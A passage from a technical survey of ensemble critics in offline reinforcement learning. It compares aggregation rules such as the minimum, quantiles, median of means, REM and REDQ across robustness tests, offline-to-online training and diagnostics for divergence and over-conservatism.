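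Yang and colleagues also removed each change in turn while corrupting all four parts of the records. Every change helped, and the Huber loss helped most. When only one part was corrupted at a time, the Huber loss was more useful against wrong rewards and next states, and the quantile was more useful against wrong states and actions. But the version without the quantile took the minimum of two critics, so the comparison changed the size of the ensemble as well as the rule. Another test isolated the rule by keeping five critics and varying only the quantile. The 10% quantile did best under mixed corruption, though Yang and colleagues recommend about 25% when only the next states are wrong.

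RIQL's number of critics, quantile and δ were chosen separately for each robot and kind of corruption, but someone with a corrupted dataset and no simulator rarely knows which kind of corruption it has. On antmaze with 20% corruption, RIQL averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4. EDAC scored zero, as it had in reruns on clean antmaze data.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended RIQL in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. Their method, TRACER, keeps RIQL's quantile across critics, but each critic estimates the whole distribution of returns, not only its average. TRACER also adds networks that predict a record's state, action or reward from that distribution and the rest of the record. It weights the loss for these predictions by 1/exp(H), where H is the entropy of the return distribution, so records with very uncertain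 returns count for less.

TRACER averaged 61.1 under random corruption and 58.1 under adversarial corruption, only one or two points more than RIQL. The gain was larger when all four parts of the records were corrupt at once, where TRACER scored 24.5 and RIQL 20.3, but plain imitation scored 16.0. Corrupted records tended to have higher entropy than clean ones, but the simulated robots behave almost deterministically. In an office with unpredictable sunshine, a correct record can also have a wide distribution of returns, and TRACER would reduce its weight.

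### The median of means

Splitting the records between critics can contain the damage from bad ones. The idea comes from a way of estimating averages called the median of means: divide the observations into K groups, average each group, and take the median of these averages. Suppose the log has 15 rewards for one heater setting, in five groups of three:

| Group | Rewards | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.0 |
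| 2 | 0.9, 1.3, 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0, 0.9, 100.1 | 34.0 |

The mean of all 15 rewards is 7.64, almost entirely because of one extreme reward. The median of the five group means is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the extreme reward were a million.

To see how reliable this is, suppose the n rewards are independent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each of the K groups contains n/K of them.

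1. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group mean is within 2σ√(K/n) of μ with probability at least 3/4.
2. The median can be further away than that only if at least half of the group means are.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−K/8).

K = 8 log(1/p) groups are therefore enough to limit the chance of failure to p. For a chance of one in a million, that means 111 groups and an error of at most 21σ/√n. For the ordinary mean, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only an error of at most 1,000σ/√n. But if the rewards were normally distributed, the ordinary mean would be within 4.9σ/√n, so the median of means gives a weaker guarantee on well-behaved data. The guarantee is also weak when K is small. With five groups, the chance that at least three of the means are too far from the true mean can be as high as 10%.

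The groups must be large enough to include genuine rare events. If one reward in ten really is 100, 73% of groups of three contain none of them, so the median will usually miss these rewards. Only 4% of groups of 30 contain none.

### ROAM and ROOM

Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extended the median of means from averages to critics. Rewards are heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, as in stock markets. Their method ROAM estimates the value of a given policy from a log:

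1. Split the logged episodes into K parts.
2. Train one critic on each part, using any standard method.
3. Take the median of the K estimates for each state and action.
4. Average these medians over the starting states and the policy's actions.

ROOM uses the same idea to learn a policy. It trains K critics on separate parts of the data and picks the action with the highest median estimate. P-ROOM, a pessimistic variant, uses a lower quantile instead of the median.

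A single extreme reward now affects only one critic. As with resampled data, the critics' disagreement also reflects the noise in the records. But each critic learns from only 1/K of the data. With K = 5, each critic would get five of the 25 demonstrations in pen-human.

The theory needs very little from the rewards. For some ε between 0 and 1, the average of |R|^(1+ε) must be finite, where R is the reward. Finite variance corresponds to ε = 1, and for smaller ε the variance may be infinite. For linear critics, Zhu and colleagues proved that with probability 1 − p, ROAM's error is at most of the order

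(1/λ) × (E|R|^(1+ε))^(1/(1+ε)) × (log(1/p)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

where λ is larger when the data cover the features better. With finite variance, halving the error takes four times as many records. With ε = 0.5, it takes eight times as many. The proof assumes independent transitions and a true value that is linear in known features.

The theoretical support for P-ROOM is weaker. Zhu and colleagues state that a low quantile lies below the true optimal value with high probability, but their proof applies Hoeffding's inequality in the wrong direction, to an event that their own assumptions make likely. The earlier figure of 1/32 for the minimum of five critics gives the claim some support, but only if the critics' errors are independent.

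Zhu and colleagues first tested ROAM on Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task, adding heavy-tailed noise to the logged rewards. ROAM was more accurate than an ordinary critic, and its advantage shrank as the tails became lighter. Averaging the K critics didn't protect as well against the noise. The most accurate version took the median inside every TD target. The theory doesn't cover this version because its critics are no longer independent. Resampling the data for each critic worked about as well as splitting it.

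In policy learning on Cartpole, ROOM did better than an LCB with β = 2 computed from resampled critics. P-ROOM improved on ROOM, and quantiles from 10% to 40% all worked fairly well.

On D4RL data with added noise, ROOM and P-ROOM both outperformed SQL, the offline method they were built on, and in a simulated kitchen they roughly tripled its score. In these tests P-ROOM used the 0% quantile, which is the minimum of five critics. When Zhu and colleagues used IQL instead of SQL, ROOM improved on IQL by an average of 26% over nine datasets, and P-ROOM by 22%. P-ROOM's extra pessimism brought no overall benefit with IQL, perhaps because IQL already avoids unseen actions.

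They also tested SAC-N with ten critics on halfcheetah's medium data. Without added noise, SAC-N learned almost identically with the minimum and with an LCB with β = 2. With heavy-tailed rewards, the minimum held up but the LCB failed completely. One likely reason is that the LCB is sensitive to a single very high estimate. This is consistent with the RIQL tests, where IQL's minimum collapsed because of wrong next states, but IQL performed much better when only the rewards were wrong.

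### Averaging the lowest estimates

Another compromise between the minimum and the mean is to average the k lowest estimates. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) does this in a method called PhyB. Its ensemble consists of dynamics models, which predict the next state and reward, rather than critics. For each state and action, PhyB draws ten models from a larger pool and computes the value qᵢ of each model's predicted next step. It then averages the five lowest values with weights proportional to exp(−qᵢ/λ), where λ is 0.33.

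Suppose the lowest three of five values are 8, 9 and 10, and k is 3. Their plain average is 9. The weighted average is 8.4 with λ = 1 and 8.05 with λ = 0.33, which is almost the minimum. The rule's caution therefore depends on the spread of the values relative to λ. Unlike a quantile, the rule always includes the lowest value, so it doesn't protect against a model whose estimate is far too low. If the 8 became −400, even the plain average would drop to −127.

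Like the LCB, the weighted average has the defect that raising one estimate can lower the result. With λ = 0.33, raising the middle value from 9 to 10 lowers the result from 8.05 to 8.01, because more weight moves to the 8. Lin and colleagues state that PhyB's backups contract with factor γ. That is true for fixed weights, but not in general if the program recalculates the weights from the current values.

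PhyB still performed well, averaging 91.0 on the 18 D4RL robot datasets with the same N and k throughout. Less pessimism usually gave better scores on the medium-expert datasets, where keeping the lowest eight of ten models averaged 115 and keeping the lowest four averaged 106. Using a single model from the pessimistic subset reduced the average over 12 datasets from 103 to 92, so combining several models helped. Lin and colleagues did not test the rule with an ensemble of critics.

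### Online rules not yet tested offline

*Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains several policies together with several critics. Each policy proposes a next action, and the method takes a quantile of the critics' estimates for that action. The TD target then uses the median of these quantiles across the policies. After 300,000 steps in five simulated robot tasks, the method was significantly better than a version of TD3 on two tasks and equal on three. Compared with REDQ, which takes the minimum of two critics drawn at random from a larger ensemble, it was better on none and worse on two. All of these agents could explore. Wu and colleagues did not test the method offline, where the median across policies would add no pessimism if most of the policies had moved towards the same overrated actions.

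In *Quantile of Means*, Cassel and Rosenberg (2026) generalise the median of means to any quantile. They split the observations into groups, divide each group's sum by the group's size plus one, and take a low quantile of the results. If the observations are never negative, each of these slightly reduced averages is below the true mean with probability at least 1/13, whatever the distribution. With 120 groups, the second-lowest average is below the true mean at least 99% of the time. An earlier version used the minimum, but its guarantee covered only yes-or-no outcomes and symmetric distributions.

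Cassel and Rosenberg's algorithm minimises losses, so a low estimate makes an action look attractive and encourages exploration. With rewards, the same estimate would be pessimistic. For simple averages of non-negative rewards, the estimate provides the kind of lower bound that the proof for P-ROOM fails to establish. An action with no records would get an estimate of 0, the lowest possible value, from every group. But they prove their results for tabular problems in which the agent collects its own data. They did not test the rule offline, and dividing a fixed log among 120 critics would leave each with less than 1% of it.

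## Averages, mixtures and learned rules

The average of the critics' estimates is steadier than a single estimate, but it subtracts nothing for uncertainty. Several rules are more pessimistic than the average but less so than the minimum, and they can be enough when something else already keeps the policy near the data.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Suppose that each critic's estimate has variance σ² and that any two critics have correlation ρ. Averaging N critics leaves the error they share unchanged and divides the variance of their individual errors by N, so

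variance of the mean = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

With ten uncorrelated critics, the variance of the average is 0.1σ², a standard deviation of 0.32σ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.8σ² + 0.02σ² = 0.82σ², a standard deviation of 0.91σ. Even a million critics would only reduce that to 0.89σ.

Lower variance also reduces the overestimation that comes from choosing the highest estimate. If three actions are equally good and have independent normal errors, one critic's highest estimate is too high by 0.85σ on average. Averaging ten uncorrelated critics reduces this to 0.27σ, but averaging ten critics with ρ = 0.8 reduces it only to 0.77σ.

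*Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced MeanQ, an online algorithm for Atari games that uses averaging to reduce the variance of its targets. All its critics train towards the average of their estimates, but each draws its own batches of transitions, which makes their errors less correlated. Each critic's batch needs next-state estimates from every critic, so five critics require 25 evaluations per step instead of five. With five critics, the targets were steady enough that MeanQ could do without a target network in some cases. The benefit was much smaller when the critics shared their batches.

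Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the critics share. If every critic overestimates the value of the policy's next action by 0.5, so does their mean, and the error still builds up over repeated backups. An offline agent can't correct such a bias by exploring, the way MeanQ's agent can.

### Random mixtures on Atari

Averages have nevertheless worked well offline when the data were broad. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020) trained new agents only on the transitions that DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, had collected while learning 60 Atari games. Each dataset holds about 50 million transitions, from the agent's earliest play to its final policy.

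One of them, Ensemble-DQN, trains 200 critics with separate targets and chooses actions by their mean. An averaged version uses the mean in the targets too. Their own method, random ensemble mixture (REM), draws new random weights αₖ for each batch, which are non-negative and add up to 1. It trains the weighted average of the critics towards

y = r + γ max over a′ of Σ αₖ Q′ₖ(s′, a′)

with the same weights on both sides. If three critics value the next action at 12, 10 and 8, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 10.6, and weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 give 9.2. Over many draws the result averages 10, the plain mean, so REM isn't pessimistic.

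The table shows median scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the fully trained online DQN agent. QR-DQN learns the distribution of returns.

| Offline method | Games won against online DQN | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| REM | 49 | 123.8 |
| QR-DQN | 45 | 118.9 |
| Averaged Ensemble-DQN | 43 | 112.1 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 41 | 111.9 |
| Ensemble-DQN | 39 | 111.0 |
| DQN, original optimiser | 17 | 83.4 |

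Plain averaging barely improved on a single DQN with the same optimiser. This fits the variance formula, because the 200 critics shared all layers except the last and trained on the same batches, so their errors were probably highly correlated. REM gained 12 points, less than half of DQN's gain from changing optimiser.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that REM's random weights make training more robust, as dropout does. With 200 critics, however, the mixture typically differs from the plain mean by only about 4% of the critics' standard deviation. It may also matter that REM requires only the mixtures to match their targets, while Ensemble-DQN trains every critic to match its own. REM did even better with separate networks. In preliminary experiments on five games, it also did substantially better than taking the minimum in the target.

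### Why the same rule failed on the simulated robots

On D4RL's simulated robots, REM averaged only 6.2 in An and colleagues' tests, even with the best of nine ensemble sizes. The *Supplementary Material for Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* reports REM's scores averaged over the three robots: about 16 on each of the two replay datasets, 3 on random data, 2 on expert data and almost zero on medium and medium-expert data.

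Data coverage explains part of this, because the replay datasets, like the Atari records, come from many different policies. When Agarwal and colleagues kept only 10% of the episodes for five of the games, REM still roughly matched the online DQN agent on most of them. With 1%, its performance dropped sharply. The quality of play mattered less. When trained on only the first tenth of the Atari records, from before the agent played well, REM still beat the best policy in those data on most games.

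But coverage can't be the whole explanation. D4RL's full-replay datasets also contain the complete experience of an agent in training, yet REM scored 16 on them, compared with 52 for ordinary SAC and 94 for SAC-N.

A second difference is the kind of action. An Atari agent chooses from at most 18 joystick and button combinations, and a broad log contains most of them in many similar situations. A robot's policy can adjust several continuous numbers at once, following the critic's gradient to a combination that is absent from the data. But having few actions isn't enough protection by itself. Fujimoto and colleagues found that standard algorithms failed on Atari when one partly trained agent had collected all the data.

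The robot version of REM also had no penalty on unseen actions, because An and colleagues built it on SAC and replaced SAC's two-critic minimum with the random mixture. Agarwal and colleagues' robot experiment suggests that even a mild penalty can help. They recorded the whole training history of DDPG agents, which have a single critic, and trained new agents on it. DDPG did poorly, but TD3, which uses the two-critic minimum, clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data and roughly matched BCQ. TD3 differs from DDPG in other ways too, so the minimum may explain only part of its advantage over DDPG.

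### Softer versions of the minimum

BCQ, the method that chooses among imitated actions, computes its targets from a mixture of the lowest and highest estimates:

0.75 × minimum + 0.25 × maximum

With two critics, the minimum is m − s and the maximum is m + s, so the mixture equals m − 0.5s. This is an LCB with β = 0.5, which is half as pessimistic as the minimum.

With more critics, the mixture can exceed the mean. For action D in the earlier example, with estimates of 30, 11, 11, 11 and 11, the mixture is 15.75 and the mean is 14.8. This happens whenever the highest estimate is more than three times as far from the mean as the lowest. The mixture is therefore a poor choice if single critics sometimes produce very high values.

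Another way to soften the minimum is to take it over only two critics at a time. REDQ (randomized ensembled double Q-learning), an online algorithm from 2021, trains ten critics. For each update, it draws two of them at random and uses the lower estimate in the target. The policy update uses the mean of all ten. Averaging the lower estimate over every possible pair gives a simple formula. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half their difference, so

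average pair minimum = m − δ/2

where δ is the average absolute difference between two critics' estimates. For action D, four of the ten pairs differ by 19 and the rest agree, so δ is 7.6 and the result is 14.8 − 3.8 = 11.

REDQ takes the minimum of two randomly chosen critics. For independent normal estimates, this subtracts 0.56σ on average, whatever the size of the ensemble. The minimum of all critics in an ensemble of ten subtracts 1.54σ. REDQ can therefore use more critics for steadier estimates without becoming more pessimistic.

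A designer can also choose the multiplier and use m − cδ. If the highest of N estimates rises by a small amount, the result changes by (1 − 2c)/N times that amount. As long as c is at most 0.5, the result therefore never falls when an estimate rises, and tabular backups contract with factor γ. With ten critics, raising an estimate can lower the LCB once β exceeds 0.33. At c = 0.5, the pairwise rule subtracts about as much as an LCB with β = 0.61, so it allows almost twice the pessimism before raising one critic's estimate can lower the result.

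### Learning the coefficient

Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, let the program learn this multiplier. Their method, DEA, has one coefficient for the targets and another for the policy update:

- Target estimate: m′ + κ_target δ′
- Policy estimate: m + κ_policy δ

Here m′ and δ′ come from the target networks. A negative coefficient makes the value estimate pessimistic, and a positive one makes it optimistic. With two critics, a coefficient of −0.5 gives the minimum of their two estimates.

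DEA adjusts both coefficients to reduce the absolute difference between the policy estimate for the recorded action and its TD target, divided by the critics' disagreement. The division cancels the disagreement in the gradient, which then depends only on the sign of each difference, so transitions on which the critics disagree strongly have no more influence than others.

If the targets are higher than the estimates on most transitions, κ_target falls and κ_policy rises, which makes the targets more pessimistic and the policy more likely to try actions on which the critics disagree. According to Werge and colleagues, the targets are usually higher because SAC's entropy bonus raises them.

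That combination makes sense for an agent that can explore, and Werge and colleagues tested DEA on such agents, with small and large ensembles and with few or many updates per step. Offline, a positive κ_policy would reward the policy for choosing unseen actions. The two coefficients also respond to the same signal with opposite signs, so they tend to move in opposite directions. An offline method may need caution in both the critic and the policy.

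Another problem is that a TD error on a logged transition indicates whether the critics' estimates are consistent with each other, but not whether the value of an unseen action is correct. If the critics overestimate the value of 80% power and that error has already propagated to earlier states, the TD errors can be zero. The online results therefore can't show whether learned coefficients would be safe with a fixed dataset.

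### When the policy already stays near the data

BCQ's mixture is less pessimistic than SAC's minimum, but in An and colleagues' tests on the 18 robot datasets, BCQ averaged 64.2 and SAC averaged 16.2. BCQ also restricts the policy to actions like those in the log, which evidently mattered much more than the aggregation rule.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the minimum directly with BCQ's mixture on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million transitions each. They also penalised the policy for departing from the logged actions. With two critics, the minimum did slightly better on every robot except hopper. With the mixture, training with one critic sometimes failed to produce a good policy, and four critics were only marginally better than two. They tuned the penalty's strength for each variant, so a stronger penalty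 may have made up for a milder rule. The choice of rule could matter more when the penalty can't be tuned.

Two overlapping safeguards can also make a method too cautious, as when CQL's scores fell with a hundred critics. This doesn't happen with every combination. In PBRL's policy update, for example, the minimum did best, although the mean worked reasonably well.

More recent methods use more flexible policies. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) introduced FQL, which trains a flow policy only to imitate the logged actions. A separate policy that produces its action in a single step then learns to choose actions with high critic values while staying close to the flow policy, as *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) explains.

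How much pessimism such methods still need is less clear. *Q-Flow* (2026) reports results in a standard setting and an advanced one, but the advanced setting uses larger ensembles and pessimistic values on harder tasks, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Li and Levine found that the plain mean worked better than an LCB in the large humanoid maze, which is more direct evidence but comes from a single maze.

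A second critic can still be necessary when a policy stays near the data, as an ablation in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows. Yang, Park and colleagues (September 2026) removed the ensemble from FQL and from ReBRAC, which combines the two-critic minimum with an imitation term. They also tested their own method, ALBUM. The table gives success rates in percent on three OGBench tasks, averaged over eight runs.

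| Method | Large ant maze | Scene | 3×3 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 95.8 | 52.0 | 6.5 |
| ReBRAC, one critic | 7.0 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| FQL | 88.0 | 84.8 | 10.8 |
| FQL, one critic | 54.0 | 58.5 | 8.2 |
| ALBUM with an ensemble | 91.8 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| ALBUM, one critic | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.0 |

Averaged over the tasks, ReBRAC's success rate fell by 87% and FQL's by 34%. The effect was small on the puzzle, but neither method solved it reliably in the first place. In the maze, FQL's success rate with one critic had a standard deviation of 42 points across runs, so some runs still worked well and others failed.

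This ablation compares one critic with two, not the mean with the minimum. A second critic reduces random error under either rule, so the ablation can't separate that benefit from the effect of pessimism. Yang and colleagues also kept the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the complete methods. With one critic, a stronger imitation term might have recovered some of the lost performance.

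ALBUM didn't need an ensemble, probably because its critic never uses the value of an action that the policy proposes. It learns Q(s,a) for each logged action and V(s) for each state. The loss pushes both values down, but penalises Q(s,a) for falling below r + γV(s′), and V(s) for falling below Q(s,a). It also penalises both for falling below the rewards collected over several logged steps plus the value of the state reached. An imitation term keeps the policy close to the logged actions, since the critic's values for other actions are still extrapolations.

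Over 50 OGBench tasks, ALBUM averaged 43.4, almost the same as FQL's 43.6 and well above ReBRAC's 31.0. However, ALBUM's theoretical guarantees assume a deterministic environment. In a random one, a lucky sequence of logged rewards could push a value estimate too high, and ALBUM has no second critic to correct it.

### Continuing to train online

Some users train a policy offline and then let it continue learning in the real environment. Using the minimum can slow this second phase. Suppose that 60% heater power has a true value of 12, but ten critics value it at 11 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Their minimum is typically about 9.5, so the policy stays with the familiar 40% setting, valued at 10.3, and may collect little data that would correct the estimate. Taking the minimum of each pair of critics and averaging over the pairs gives about 10.4, which is just enough for the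 policy to try 60%.

In *ENOTO*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared several rules for this phase. They trained ten critics offline on nine robot datasets, using CQL's penalty and the minimum rule, then removed the penalty and continued training online for 250,000 steps. Removing the penalty had caused unstable training and sudden drops in performance with ordinary SAC and two critics, but training remained fairly stable with the minimum of ten critics.

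Starting from the ten-critic agents, they changed only the rule in the TD target:

| Rule | Result during online training |
|---|---|
| Minimum of all ten | Very stable, but slow on halfcheetah and walker2d |
| Mean, or REM's random mixture | Excellent on halfcheetah, unstable and poor on walker2d and hopper |
| Minimum of a random pair | Fast on most datasets, slightly unstable on hopper's medium-replay data |
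| Average pair minimum | Similar to the random pair, but slightly more stable |

Zhao and colleagues chose the average pair minimum, which subtracts a little over a third as much as the minimum of ten with the same networks. The mean's good results on halfcheetah agree with the offline experiments, where halfcheetah needed far fewer critics than hopper. Someone who tested only on halfcheetah could wrongly conclude that no pessimism is necessary after the switch.

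*ENOTO* also tests whether to keep the offline data during the online phase. Keeping the data slowed improvement, and discarding it caused no significant drop in performance.

*Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) instead found the minimum of the whole ensemble sufficient for both the targets and the policy, in both the offline and online phases. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since the minimum can reach a good policy but do so more slowly than a milder rule. Keeping the same rule also avoids a sudden change in the targets when the online phase begins.

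*Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Boney and colleagues, 2022) combines REDQ's rules with an imitation term whose weight changes during online training. On hopper, removing the imitation term worked well after training on random data but caused an immediate collapse after training on medium or medium-expert data. Keeping it at full strength prevented collapses but made learning very slow. The method therefore lowers the weight while the average return is below a target, and raises it when the latest return drops below the recent average. Unlike DEA's coefficients, the weight depends on measured returns, which are available only once the policy is running.

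The best degree of caution also depends on whether the environment has changed since the offline data were collected. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that differ in how strongly they avoid uncertain predictions. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was unchanged, while the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. The uncertainty came from a learned model of the environment, not from disagreement among critics. The proposed method keeps several policies from offline training and learns online which one to use in each state.

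## Recognising instability and excess caution, and setting the strength

A poor score can mean that a policy was too bold or too cautious, and someone with only logged data never sees the score. The critics' estimates provide some evidence of which problem occurred, but the program must record them throughout training.

### What to record during training

Before training, set aside a few thousand logged transitions and use the same ones for every check, because random batches differ for reasons unrelated to training. Then record these figures every few thousand steps:

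1. The mean of the critics' estimates for the logged actions, and the logarithm of their mean absolute value.
2. The critics' disagreement about the logged action, the policy's action and a random action in the same states.
3. The gap in disagreement, which is the figure for random actions minus the figure for logged ones.
4. How much the TD target for each transition has changed since the last check and, with separate targets, its variance across critics.
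5. The distance between the policy's action and the logged action.

For the last figure, An and colleagues drew 500,000 state-action pairs from each dataset and measured the straight-line distance between the logged action and one sampled from the trained policy. It helps to compute the same distance for an imitation policy as a reference point, because if the old controller acted at random, even a policy that only imitates it will be far from most logged actions.

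The estimates also have to fall within the range of achievable returns. If the heating program can never earn more than 0.2 points per step and γ is 0.99, no value can exceed 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, apart from any entropy bonus. The discounted rewards that followed each logged action serve as a lower reference. If logged actions in some state reliably earned 10 and the critics' estimate for them is 3, either the pessimism is too strong or the new policy is worse than the old one. An estimate of 14 is harder to judge, because the new policy may be better than the old one.

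Three common failures leave different patterns in these records:

| Failure | Estimates for logged actions | Disagreement | Policy's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Keep growing, eventually past any achievable return | Often grows with the estimates | Often at the limits of the allowed range |
| Collapse of disagreement | Too high, but possibly steady | Almost the same for random and logged actions | Far from the data |
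| Over-conservatism | Well below the returns in the data | High for all actions, or very high just outside the data | Close to the imitation policy's |

The critics can agree about the policy's own actions and still overvalue them. The policy update favours actions on which the critics agree, so it will find any unseen action where they agree on a value that is too high. Measuring disagreement on random actions provides a check that the policy hasn't influenced, and logged actions with a little added noise provide a harder one. It also helps to measure at several points in training, because Nikulin and colleagues found that disagreement about random actions keeps growing long after disagreement about logged actions has levelled off.

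### The variance-boosting test

An experiment in the *Supplementary Material for Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* produced two of these failures on walker2d's expert dataset. An and colleagues added a term to SAC-N, weighted by c, that rewards the critics for disagreeing about logged actions. They compared this with EDAC, which diversifies the critics' slopes instead, and used the same number of critics throughout.

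| Method | Actual return | Average Q | Disagreement, logged actions | Disagreement, random actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance term, c = 50 | 511 | Overflow | – | – | – |
| Variance term, c = 100 | 20 | −95 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Variance term, c = 200 | 368 | −929 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 4.5 |
| EDAC | 5,236 | 392 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

With c = 50, the estimates grew until the computer could no longer represent them. With the larger weights, they stayed finite but became far too low, since both policies earned positive returns. The return alone would not have shown this difference, because the run that diverged scored higher than both pessimistic runs.

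EDAC's average of 392 is plausible. A return of 5,236 over an episode of 1,000 steps is about 5.2 per step, which gives a discounted return of roughly 520 with γ = 0.99. This comparison assumes the rewards kept their original scale, but An and colleagues normalised rewards in some runs on this dataset.

The critics disagreed more about random actions with c = 200 than with EDAC (15.1 against 10.5), yet the policy was much worse. The difference in disagreement between logged and unseen actions matters more than the overall level because the policy compares actions with each other. Suppose a logged action has a mean estimate of 10 and an overrated unseen action has a mean estimate of 14. For ten independent normal estimates, the minimum is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation is 10 for both actions, both estimates fall by 15.4 and the unseen action's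 is still higher by 4. If it is 1 for the logged action and 4 for the unseen one, the estimates become 8.5 and 7.8, so the logged action ranks higher even though the deductions are much smaller.

High disagreement about logged actions is also harmful in itself, because a shared target subtracts a multiple of it at every backup. With ten critics and next actions similar to the logged ones, the deductions would total about 99 × 1.54 × 1.2 ≈ 180 for EDAC and 1,600 for c = 200. These figures are very rough, but they show how a term meant to help detect unseen actions can push every value below zero.

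The size of the gap depends on the scale of the rewards, so a ratio is easier to compare between tasks. The estimates from EDAC's critics differed almost nine times as much for random actions as for logged ones, while with the variance term the ratio was only 1.3 or 1.4. These figures come from one dataset with a narrow range of behaviour, and no single ratio guarantees a good policy. But a ratio near 1 means the rule subtracts about as much from familiar actions as from unfamiliar ones, and changing β or N can't correct that.

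### Excess caution in the scores

An and colleagues' full results for CQL on D4RL's medium datasets show how its scores changed as they added critics:

| Method | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, 2 critics | 46.9 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| CQL, 5 critics | 47.1 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| CQL, 10 critics | 45.9 | 60.1 | 70.9 |
| CQL, 50 critics | 44.2 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
| CQL, 100 critics | 43.7 | 43.7 | 71.3 |
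| Imitation | 43.2 | 54.1 | 70.9 |
| SAC-N | 67.5 | 100.3 | 87.9 |

With 100 critics, CQL scored almost the same as imitation on halfcheetah and walker2d, and worse than imitation on hopper. Combining two penalties probably caused this, since SAC-N, which lacks CQL's penalty, did far better with up to 500 critics. Adding EDAC's diversity term instead of more critics raised CQL's hopper score to 69.2 at best, but this gain was no larger than the variation between runs.

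EDAC can become too cautious even without CQL. On hopper's random data, it scored 25.3 without the diversity penalty, 9.3 with η = 0.5, 6.7 with η = 1, 3.8 with η = 2 and 1.9 with η = 5. Imitation scored 3.7, so the strongest penalty produced a worse policy than copying random behaviour did. The same penalties did no harm on expert data, so excess caution is easy to miss in a test on that data.

### When the network was the problem

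A score close to imitation's can result from over-conservatism or from a network that is too small. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) found a case where adding data made policies worse. They trained simulated robots on data from a single task, such as standing, and then added data from other tasks, such as walking and running, with rewards recalculated for standing. All the original data remained, yet IQL's average score on the humanoid robot's tasks fell from 74.8 to 26.1.

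They first suspected over-conservatism, because all the affected methods keep the policy near the logged actions, and most of those actions now served other purposes. To test this, they left training unchanged but sampled 50 actions from the trained policy at each step and executed the one with the highest estimated value. This should help if the policy is too conservative and the data cover the sampled actions well. It did help on a four-legged robot, where data from an exploring agent gave good coverage, but IQL's score on the humanoid fell from 92.1 to 80.9 even with a larger network. On D4RL, the same test raised IQL's average from 65.2 to 77.2 on antmaze and lowered it from 88.1 to 72.3 on the running robots.

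A larger network was the remedy that worked for all the methods. Summed over four robots, IQL's score on the mixed data rose from 285 to 373, and TD3+BC's from 276 to 370. Most of the added capacity went to the actor, which grew from two layers of 256 units to five layers of 1,024, while the critics gained only one layer. Cetin and colleagues improved the results only slightly more by using five critics instead of two and an adjustable pessimism coefficient. So before weakening the pessimism, it makes sense to check whether a larger actor solves the problem.

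Earlier researchers had also blamed over-conservatism for poor results on datasets with 90% random behaviour and 10% good behaviour, and responded by sampling the good episodes more often. Cetin and colleagues reached comparable scores with ordinary sampling and larger networks. They chose the settings for all these experiments by measuring return in the simulator, so a user who has only logged data can't count on the same gains.

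Divergence can also begin in the network. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a feedback loop called self-excitation. An update that moves Q(s,a) towards its target also changes the estimate for the next state and action, and so changes the target. Suppose an estimate is 1 below its target and an update raises it by 0.10. If the same update raises the next estimate by 0.12, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target rises by 0.99 × 0.12 = 0.119. The difference grows from 1 to 1.019, and further updates widen it again.

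For a whole dataset, let G(X, X) describe how strongly training on each logged pair moves the estimates for all the logged pairs, and let G(X*, X) describe how strongly it moves the estimates for the next states and the policy's actions there. Errors grow without limit if the matrix

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. This is closely related to the condition on C in the analysis by Ghasemipour and colleagues, since C combines the same two matrices. When Yue and colleagues trained with different discount factors, the largest eigenvalue correctly indicated which runs would diverge. Their analysis leaves out the slowly changing target network and any term that keeps the policy near the data, both of which normally slow the loop.

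The theory also predicts that with Adam, the usual optimiser, the estimates of a network with L layers eventually grow like the number of steps to the power L. For three layers, doubling the number of steps multiplies the estimates by eight. A plot of log Q against steps gets less steep as this growth continues, so the estimates can look as if they are levelling off. Plotting log Q against the logarithm of steps instead gives a straight line, with a slope of 3 for three layers.

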